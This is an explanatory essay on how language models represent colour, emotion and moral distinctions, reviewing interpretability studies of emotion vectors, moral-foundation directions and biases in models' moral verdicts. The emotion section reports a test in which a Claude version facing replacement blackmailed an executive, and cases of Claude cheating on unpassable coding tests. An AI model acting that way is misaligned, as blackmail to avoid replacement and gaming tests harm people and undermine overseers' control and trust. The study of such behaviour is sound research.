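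The method matched colours correctly for people with typical colour vision, but it could not align colour-blind people's judgements with theirs. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita et al., 2023) also aligned typical people's judgements with GPT-4's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the model represents how similar colours seem to people. It doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone, because GPT-4 had also learned from images.

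### Exchanging every colour

In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might give one person the experience that a marigold gives another. Each would have learned to call the violet "blue", so they would never notice the difference. A simple colour circle shows how this could defeat the structural view. Put red at 0 degrees, blue at 90, green at 180 and yellow at 270, and suppose that how different two hues look depends only on the angle between them. Now add 180 degrees to every hue. Red and green change places, and so do blue and yellow, but for any two hues a and b

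(a + 180°) − (b + 180°) = a − b

so every similarity stays the same. Someone whose experiences had changed places in this way, whom philosophers call Invert, would have the experience of green when looking at a tomato. She would still call it "red" and say that it looks more like an orange than like a cucumber. The unlabelled matching above would score exactly as well with all the colours exchanged as with none, so similarities alone couldn't determine which experience was which. (A turn of 45 degrees would be easier to detect. It would replace pure red with orange, which always looks like a mixture.)

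The circle of months has the same symmetry. If only distances within the year counted, January and July could change places. Words such as "ski" prevent this, and words such as "blood" and "grass" fix which colour word belongs where. But they don't fix which experience goes with each colour word, because Invert also writes that blood is red. If she writes exactly what everyone else writes, no training on text could reveal her experiences, just as the log couldn't reveal the colour of the lamp, which it never recorded. Her friends couldn't discover the difference by talking to her either. So the argument counts against the structural view, but it doesn't show that language models are worse placed than people to know how Invert sees red.

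The usual reply is that human colour experience isn't a symmetric circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* lists several irregularities. Yellow is most vivid when it is light, whereas blue and red are most vivid when they are darker. Invert would therefore say that the most vivid blues are lighter than the most vivid yellows, and people would notice. There are also more distinguishable shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so she couldn't tell apart some shades that other people can. Dark yellow looks brown, while dark blue still looks blue. The psychologist Stephen Palmer found exchanges that avoid the lightness problem, such as swapping only red and green, but these conflict with some of the other irregularities.

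The experiment with 93 colours supports this reply. If human colour space were perfectly symmetric, the method would have been no more likely to find the correct matching than an inverted one.

Defenders of the inverted spectrum answer that it doesn't have to happen in humans. Ned Block argues that it would be enough if some possible creature had a symmetric set of colour experiences. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that no set of colour experiences could be symmetric.

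Even if they are right, the asymmetry shows only that no other human colour experience could take red's place in the pattern, not that anything in that place must be an experience. A spreadsheet of people's judgements of the 93 colours has exactly the human structure, but nobody thinks it knows what red looks like. A defender of the structural view can reply that the relations have to hold between experiences, not between numbers in a table. But then we can use a matching structure to work out which experiences a language model has only if we already know that it has some.

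### Emotion concepts in Claude

Emotions are in one way easier to study in a language model than colours, because they affect people's behaviour as well as their experience. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotion words. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in unemotional dialogues.

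The resulting vectors varied most along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and another scale ran from calm to intense. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions on these scales correlated with the ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect simple word embeddings to show something similar.

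The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user was happy in both versions.

Adding the vectors to the activations also changed what Claude did. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant at a company. It found out that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without intervention it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Sofroniew and colleagues then added or subtracted a vector with 5% of the activations' typical length:

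| Intervention | Trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect wasn't just from making the model more negative. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In one such task with "desperate" increased, Claude cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. Increasing "loving" made Claude more likely to agree with users' delusions, while decreasing it made Claude harsher.

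Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, meaning that an internal representation of an emotion leads the model to behave as a person with that emotion might. They decline to conclude that Claude feels anything. The model uses the same vectors for Claude, the user and characters in a story, and they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state. It did well on test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so they didn't trust it.

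Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. They point out that the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and situations, so a consistent vector for fear seems to them more like a learned concept of fear. The vector's consistency is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each vector is an average over many stories and would look consistent even if the individual cases varied.

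Their other objection is that human emotions reorganise how the mind works, whereas Claude's emotion vectors only influence its output, as any other part of the context does. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. Claude runs through the same layers however strongly a vector is active, but its attention weights depend on its activations, so researchers could check whether adding the "terrified" vector makes its attention heads concentrate on threats. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what Claude wrote and chose, which doesn't settle whether the vectors change its attention in this way.

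The emotion vectors help a model predict what a frightened or desperate person will do. Lewis might have counted this as a small part of knowing what fear is like, since one of his lists of the abilities involved includes predicting one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. But in 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who could predict every human response, including laughter at jokes and solemnity at an armistice commemoration, without having any sense of humour or compassion. Anyone who thinks the Martian is missing something will think the same about a model that shows no evidence of fear beyond predicting frightened people well.

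### Whether a model has experiences of its own

Functionalists hold that an experience depends on what a state does in a system, not on what the system is made of. For them, the reorganisation that Goldenberg and Gross ask for would be relevant evidence, and so is the workspace-like structure that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, despite its differences from the brain's workspace. Goldenberg and Gross say they would attribute emotions to a language model that met their conditions, even if it had no body. But they don't require an emotion to be consciously felt, so meeting those conditions wouldn't establish that the model felt anything.

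Biological views hold that consciousness requires more than the right organisation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that it probably depends on being a living organism that has to regulate its own body to survive. If so, a program that copied the functions of fear would not feel afraid, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. It is hard to show which features of life are necessary, because every clear case of consciousness so far has all of them.

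Agnostics think we can't tell from the evidence which of these positions is right. The philosopher Tom McClelland argued in 2025 that we don't understand consciousness well enough to tell whether a machine could have it, and that we may never. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise leave the question open.

Asking the model doesn't help much. The forum post *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* explains why its author long dismissed models' claims to be conscious. The author reasoned that people and computers in science fiction claim to be conscious, so a model that imitates either will claim it too. The author is now less sure, but models' answers also depend heavily on training. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop running it, the version with only pretraining answered that it had no personal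 desires or fears about its own existence. After post-training, it wrote that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

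## How are moral distinctions represented?

Emotion and morality are hard to separate in text, because stories about cruelty are usually also about fear or grief. A direction that seems to represent wrongness might only represent how unpleasant a text is. It might also respond to words such as "wrong" or "morally", or track what people tend to disapprove of.

Much of the research on this question uses moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others. It holds that moral judgements draw on several innate concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory treats care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and the other three as binding groups together. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue instead that moral judgements largely come down to perceived harm, while Oliver Scott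 Curry and colleagues derive seven moral domains from problems of cooperation. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, found that the relations between the foundations vary a lot between societies, so the division into two groups may not hold outside the West.

### From pairs of sentences to a direction

In 2021 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early transformer. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), Freire, Tan and Emmons looked for a direction for well-being in newer models, using pairs of situations in which one was more pleasant than the other. One pair compares a new toothbrush that has soft bristles with one that hurts the gums. They put each pair into a prompt in both orders, subtracted one resulting vector from the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most.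 They used labels only to determine which end of the direction was the pleasant one. With the best model and prompt, this single direction picked out the more pleasant situation in 73.7% of new pairs, nearly as many as a BERT model trained on the whole labelled dataset (74.6%). Pairs like the toothbrush example involve no wrongdoing, so this direction represents pleasantness rather than a moral distinction.

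To find a direction for one moral foundation, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ in moral content and as little else as possible. An invented pair for care is "She laughed at the boy who had fallen" and "She waved at the boy who had arrived". As with truth, the simplest direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of sentences. Features the sets share, such as length and grammar, cancel out. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as the direction.

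Either way, the result separates text about moral matters from other text. Separating right from wrong requires pairs in which both sentences are about moral matters. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses such pairs, including "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground".

### Six overlapping directions

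Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six foundations on three base models from the OLMo family. The probes were nearly perfect at almost every layer, so the more informative result is the angles between their directions. In the smallest model, the average cosine between two foundations was about 0.26 in the middle and later layers. Suppose that each direction consists of a part m shared by all six and a part uᵢ of its own, at right angles to everything else:

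wᵢ = s m + √(1 − s²) uᵢ

The cosine between any two directions is then s², so s is about 0.51, and roughly a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six. The cosine would be 1 if the model had only a single direction for "this is about morality", and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions the same way, for sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so the method doesn't make every set of six directions overlap. But the foundations all belong to one subject, while tense and number have little to do with each other. Directions for six sports or six illnesses might overlap as much as those for the foundations do, and this comparison can't rule that out. The overlap also depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When all six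 non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53.

The overlap rose early in pretraining, from 0.06 before training to a peak of 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model may have first learned to recognise moral subjects in general and then separated them further.

The foundations did not visibly fall into the theory's two groups. At layer 7 of the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. The test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the lowest possible p-value 0.10. The p-values in this model were between 0.40 and 0.80. An automatic grouping put care and sanctity together at 10 of 16 layers, and Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model instead pairs these two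 because both concern protecting something vulnerable. But at the three layers with published cosines, they were less similar than the average pair.

The evidence is limited because each direction comes from only 32 training pairs, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from hand-written examples, and the largest model has only 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The directions for different foundations again overlapped, but the two directions for the same foundation, one from each dataset, had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of about 0.41 by the same method. So the original dataset's direction for care resembled its direction for fairness more than it resembled the direction for care from the psychologists' scenarios.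 With only five scenarios per foundation, much of this could be noise, but it suggests that the directions partly reflect how the sentences were written.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that removing a foundation's direction changed the model's continuations on that foundation more than on the others, and that adding it had the opposite effect. But Reblitz-Richardson did not compare these results with the effects of removing or adding a random direction, and the largest effects came from additions far outside the normal range.

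### Dilemmas

In a dilemma, two foundations conflict. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's 300 examples, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would prolong the patient's pain by hours, so care conflicts with authority. For each of the 15 possible conflicts, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences. If the model represented a dilemma as just the sum of its two foundations, the new probe's direction would lie in the plane spanned by the two foundation directions. The share of the direction's squared length that lies in this plane measures how closely the dilemma matches such a sum.

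The share was about 12% on average, compared with 4% for planes of two unrelated foundations and 0.1% for random directions. So the model connects a dilemma with the concerns involved in it, but only weakly. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the other 88% represents the conflict itself, and that the model represents both concerns without choosing between them, since the two contributed about equally.

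The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The probes compared dilemmas with neutral text, so any other difference between the two could account for the remaining 88%. Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis suggests that much of it is style, because the dilemmas read like small stories and the neutral sentences like plain statements. Noise also reduces the overlap, because each dilemma direction came from only 16 training pairs. A better comparison would use stories that involve both concerns without conflict, such as one about a nurse who relieves a patient's pain by following the rules.

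### Directions tested on people's own words

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five foundations in 14 larger models (7 to 70 billion parameters). They started from the psychologists' scenarios, had GPT-5 mini write more, and asked experts to check them, which gave them over 200 scenarios per foundation. They used breaches of social convention as the contrast instead of neutral sentences. This comparison is stricter because both sides describe someone behaving badly in some sense.

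Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In every base model, the labelled posts scored higher on average than posts without moral content, at least at the best layer. The separation on these posts was modest, although the paper calls the foundations highly separable. In the typical base model, a random post about authority scored above a non-moral post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. Because base models already showed this separation, the distinctions must come at least partly from pretraining. Post-training strengthened them in some model families and weakened them in others.

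These models didn't follow the theory's two groups either. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and sanctity was far from everything else in 12. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care. This finding is fairly convincing because the published cosines for the smallest OLMo model show the same pattern for fairness, even though they came from different sentences and a different method. It doesn't necessarily count against the theory as an account of people, because a model learns how people write about fairness and authority, and laws and courts involve both.

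Yu and colleagues also looked for sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. Some matched recognisable parts of a foundation, such as physical suffering and emotional distress for care. Others seem to have little to do with morality. One feature listed under authority responds to assistants, as in "assistant professor", and one listed under fairness responds to gradings of medical evidence.

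They added each foundation's direction to the activations while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. The answers shifted as expected, and almost in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This success is partly due to choosing the most responsive layer for each combination. Adding a direction from authority to care also changed the answers to a questionnaire about personal values as psychologists would predict in 76% of cases, but it changed the models' descriptions of their own politics as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

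### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) studied how models reach a verdict. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed value statements, such as the claim that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which the activations just before the answer varied most. At layer 28, the position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer.

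The same axis was also involved in other judgements. When the model judged whether words were positive or negative, positions along the axis correlated at 0.96 with positions along a separate axis for pleasantness. When it judged statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'", the correlation with an axis for truth was 0.995. Shifting the activations made the model prefer "correct" to "incorrect", but not "apple" to "banana".

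Lu and colleagues then shifted the activations while the model wrote out its reasoning on factual questions. When they pushed the activations towards agreement with a false statement, or away from agreement with a true one, the model gave more wrong answers and often made up reasons for them. For example, it argued that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary because "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed either their differences or their shared classification, depending on the direction of the push. All eight models they tested produced more of these consistent but false arguments when pushed away from the truth.

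The result doesn't show that the model represents "good" and "true" as the same thing, for two reasons. First, the model had to answer "right" or "wrong" in the alphabet task, and these are positive and negative words. Second, the correlations compare the positions of items along the axes, not the axes themselves. If true and false statements form two distinct clusters, two different axes can order them almost identically. Lu and colleagues describe the second part of the axis as *assent*, and found that in smaller models it matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. It may therefore be more closely related to the answer the model is about to give than to the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found at the end of a statement.

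Liga and colleagues found similar overlap between moral and other norms. They ran 14 models on the sentence about mocking the child, copied in the output of one attention head from the run about comforting the child, and measured how much the model's verdict improved. They did this for every head, then checked whether the ten heads that mattered most for an earlier set of moral pairs mattered as much for other kinds of norm, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip) and manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). With the word "morally" in the prompt, these ten heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the others (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90.

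The models could still distinguish the norms. When asked to categorise a sentence, they agreed with human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. Removing the direction that carried it weakened the preference for the better act by 2 to 11% in seven of eight models, whereas removing the ten heads weakened it by a fifth to a quarter. The models seem to identify moral matters but evaluate them mostly with general mechanisms.

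### Ruling out tone, wording and approval

Emotional tone is the most obvious rival explanation. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, found that turning good news into bad news on the same topic reversed the models' internal response. To test whether a direction is moral, researchers need cases where tone and morality conflict. For example, pulling out a child's rotten tooth is unpleasant but right. If a cheerful party was paid for with stolen charity money, a moral direction should group it with other thefts despite its pleasant tone.

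Reblitz-Richardson names tone as the main alternative explanation that the experiments left open. Yu and colleagues scored their scenarios with a sentiment tool and found that the moral ones weren't consistently more negative than the breaches of convention, but a rule-based tool can miss the cruelty in a plainly worded sentence. *Value Entanglement* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In some models, the moral content of a sentence affected unrelated judgements, such as whether the sentence was grammatical. The average correlation was 0.48 for moral content and 0.28 when the researchers varied only the emotional tone. So the models respond to something beyond tone, though tone still affects their judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that giving the narrator a feeling such as pride or fear, while leaving the act unchanged, reversed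 up to 20% of moral judgements.

Wording is easier to test because one can swap words and keep the subject. Liga and colleagues ran this test on 91 sparse-autoencoder features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the features' average activation.

| Subject of the prompt | Prompt ends in "morally" | Prompt ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
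| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Changing the last word made far more difference than changing the subject. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would have made these look like moral features.

A moral representation is hardest to distinguish from a representation of what people approve of. The psychologist Elliot Turiel's work suggests a partial test. People tend to treat moral rules, unlike conventions, as independent of authority, so hitting another child is still wrong if the teacher allows it, but talking without raising a hand is not. Researchers could add the teacher's permission to a story and see whether the model's activations shift along the direction. They could also use stories about societies that accepted slavery. If the direction tracks approval within the story, the activations should vary with what the people in the story thought of slavery.

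A direction that passed both tests could still track what the writers of the training text approve of, since most of them also condemn slavery and hitting children. More or better labels wouldn't help, because they also come from people. When a direction for truth follows a common misconception, researchers can find the mistake by checking the facts, but they have no agreed way to check whether an act is wrong without relying on someone's moral judgement.

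## Does representing moral distinctions amount to moral judgement?

When people make a moral judgement, they do more than sort acts into right and wrong. Suppose you hit a deer with your car on a forest road, leaving it badly injured and in pain. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for you to say whether to go ahead. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to test language models.

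To decide, you have to notice what matters, such as the deer's pain, its chances of recovery and how your friend would feel about killing it. You then have to weigh these considerations against each other and accept a verdict as your own answer to what you should do. The moral directions researchers have found in models mostly concern the noticing. A direction for care might respond to the deer's pain without determining how much the pain should count.

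### What moral judgement might require

Good judgement involves sensitivity to reasons. If the deer turns out to be only stunned, your verdict should change, but it shouldn't depend on the day of the week. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the "facsimile problem". Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that competence means giving appropriate answers *because of* the morally relevant considerations. Models could learn much of this sensitivity from text, since people often write about which details changed their minds. But a model may have been trained on discussions of every well-known dilemma, so researchers need unfamiliar cases in which they can vary one detail at a time.

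Aristotle thought that a person needs practical wisdom as well as general principles to see what a particular situation requires. He said young people can be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because wisdom takes experience. In the twentieth century, John McDowell argued that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows. Jonathan Dancy added that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, your friend's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to suggest it, but if your friend would enjoy killing a deer, that might be a reason not to suggest it.

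A neural network fits this picture better than a rulebook, because its response to one detail can depend on all the others. McDowell also doubted that an outsider with no feel for a community's concerns could predict how its members would apply a word like "cruel" to new cases. Models do this fairly well, so either McDowell was wrong about outsiders or text conveys some of the insider's view. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 acts correlated with people's at 0.95, though ratings can correlate highly even when one set is consistently harsher.

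Whoever writes down a dilemma has already picked out the relevant details. A driver who finds a deer at the roadside has to notice for herself that it is trying to stand up. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that tested models' moral abilities and found only one that made models pick the relevant details out of raw information.

David Hume held that morality depends on feeling. He argued that you find the wrongness of an act by noticing your own disapproval, not by examining the facts. On this view, someone who listed every consideration about the deer and felt nothing would not have made a moral judgement. A model can learn from text what people disapprove of, but the evidence doesn't show that it feels disapproval. Followers of Kant would object that moral judgement comes from reason, so a being without feelings could still judge.

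Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgement requires motivation. Internalists hold that if you sincerely judge that you ought to end the deer's suffering, you must be at least somewhat moved to do it. Externalists think you could make the judgement and not care. R. M. Hare suggested that people who don't care may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to mean only what others say one ought to do. Pretraining seems to teach a model this use, because the model has to predict the words of both kind and cruel people. Post-training can connect moral words more closely to behaviour. After Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude only on what it would say in reflection, for example, it behaved more honestly. But Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality far better than they act on it. An internalist could count a trained disposition as motivation, or could insist that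 the model must also want something.

Accountability is the requirement that text is least able to supply, because it depends on how others can treat whoever makes the judgement. Someone who has the deer killed may have to justify it, and may feel guilty or make amends. When a model does something wrong, Snoswell and colleagues place any blame on its user or developer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. However, a stranger who reads about the deer can judge whether that person acted rightly without being responsible for anything, so accountability may be required more for acting morally than for judging.

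### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

A sociologist might predict that most people would choose to have the deer killed, while personally thinking that killing it is wrong. Her prediction is mistaken if most people say otherwise, but her moral judgement could be mistaken even if everyone agreed with it.

MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, was built only to predict an ethicist's verdicts. She rated cases by how strongly they involved four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that reproduced her verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it could at best approximate what that one ethicist would advise. If she was wrong about a patient, the program had to reproduce her mistake to succeed. The same is true of pretraining on a larger scale, because the loss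 depends on what people wrote and not on whether they were right. *Position* (2026) finds a similar emphasis among researchers, who have mostly asked whether models' answers reflect people's values and seldom whether the models apply moral norms correctly to a case.

The usual reply is that people also learn morality from what others say. A child hears that hurting animals is wrong long before she can explain why. Later she may notice that she condemns kicking a dog but not leaving a deer to die slowly, and revise either the rule or one of her verdicts. John Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium. A model can also compare its verdicts for inconsistencies, so learning from what others say doesn't by itself rule out moral judgement.

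But the child has other evidence, because she hears the dog yelp and probably minds. Reflection can also lead her to disagree with the people who taught her. Alison Hills argues that testimony can give someone moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which requires the ability to draw the conclusion from the reasons oneself, including in new cases. Researchers can test for this ability without settling whether models have feelings. A good test would be to look for cases where a model disagrees with most people and gives sound reasons. In the reflection training, by contrast, Claude's answers came from principles Anthropic wrote, so the experiment was partly another form of instruction.

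### Noticing what matters

Current models seem good at finding the relevant considerations in a dilemma described to them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models had covered only about 60 to 75% of these points in open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write such lists for 100 dilemmas. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B captured 81%, although its open-ended answers scored only 54%.

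Zhu and Lazar think models acquire most of this knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training affects how they select and organise it in an answer. The small model's score is compatible with this, but it also suggests the test is easy. A list can include "considers the consequences for everyone affected" without showing that the model knows what those consequences are.

Moral sensitivity also involves ignoring irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that when irrelevant material was added to cases, eight models listed a different number of moral features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Models' verdicts may be less stable. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

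### The same choice in different words

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models keep the same verdict when the wording changes. They first gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people in the United States and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some dilemmas set helping others against self-interest. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they could help by doing nothing.

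Cheung and colleagues then took everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked about both doing something and not doing it. Switching the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7, because the models tended to answer "no" to both.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of versions of Llama 3.1, made to find the source of these biases. The chat version favoured inaction and "no", while the version with only pretraining and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that chat training caused the biases, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model that answered nearly at random would also show little bias.

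Lee and colleagues built 218 pairs of questions to measure the preference for inaction on a larger scale. In one version of the deer case, your friend waits for your instruction, while in the other they will kill the deer unless you intervene.

| "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend from killing it?" | What the answers favour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Killing the deer |
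| No | Yes | Not killing the deer |
| No | No | Inaction |
| Yes | Yes | Action |

Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6 to 55% of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. In Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% in the smaller model to 11% in the larger one. Lee and colleagues had deliberately selected difficult cases, where the average rate was 30%, compared with 17% in a random sample. They also counted every double "no" as bias, but someone who thinks the decision belongs to the friend could consistently refuse both to order the killing and to prevent it.

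Asking models to state a moral principle before answering usually helped. Gemma 3 27B's rate of double "no" fell from 30% to 5.5%, although its rate of double "yes" rose from 5% to 18%. Asking models to imagine the reverse situation backfired, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of double "no" from 6% to 68%. The experiments didn't compare pretrained models with finished ones, so they don't show where the bias came from.

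An unstable answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no stable view. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the two in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Applied to the deer, let p₊ be how often a model favours killing it when "yes" is the answer that favours killing ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ how often it does so when that answer is "no" ("Do you oppose it?"). Then

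stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

If a model answers "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time, its stance is 0.2, a slight lean towards killing the deer, and its bias is −0.6, a strong lean towards the word "no".

Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the answer listed second. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias was only −0.08, but when the answers were labelled A and B, it strongly preferred the one that affirmed the statement (0.42 on the same scale). Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others.

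When the models stated their decisions in their own words instead, 97.5% of the answers clearly committed to one course of action. These decisions agreed well with the models' separate numerical ratings of the options (a median correlation of 0.87). So these models seem to have fairly stable stances on familiar dilemmas, and much of the inconsistency comes from forcing an answer into "yes" or "no". These stances could still be predictions of what people would approve of. All ten models had been through post-training, so the study can't show which training stage produced the stances.

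### Weighing one wrong against another

If a model weighs wrongs by how bad they are, its choices should fit a ranking. For example, if it rates hurting someone as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than defying a teacher, it should also rate hurting someone as worse than defying a teacher. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok. Each set had seven wrongs, one for each kind of moral violation, and the models chose which wrong was worse in each of the 21 pairs. There were six sets for each model, each run with the options in both orders, for a total of 60 tests.

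The models' majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 tests, whereas random choices would do so only 0.24% of the time (7! rankings out of 2²¹ possible patterns). But the models followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair in only 8 tests. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. A habit of choosing whichever option comes first could produce such a reversal, so even a perfect ranking is weak evidence that a model weighs the wrongs against each other.

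Dancy's view allows the ranking of harm and disloyalty to differ between sets, because the acts differ. It gives no reason for the ranking to change when the same two acts swap places on the page. People are also sensitive to order, so such failures don't show that a system never weighs anything. Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the model's first token, and written reasoning before each choice might have made the rankings more stable. They tested only finished models, so their results again can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

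### Advice that readers prefer

Readers may think highly of a model's moral advice even if its verdicts depend on wording. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

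These ratings show that people found the advice convincing. Its style may partly explain why. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier study, in which people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates. Post-training rewards answers that people like, so it probably contributed to the high ratings, but Dillion and colleagues didn't test a model without it. Cheung and colleagues found that models including GPT-4o gave inconsistent advice, which a reader can't notice from one answer to one question.

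### Many moral views in one model

People disagree about cases like the deer, and the two stages of training treat this disagreement differently. Suppose that 70% of writers say you should have it killed and 30% say you shouldn't. In pretraining, the expected loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the first view. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so pretraining rewards keeping the minority view at its actual share. It also rewards learning who holds which view, since a hunting forum and an animal sanctuary's website are likely to differ.

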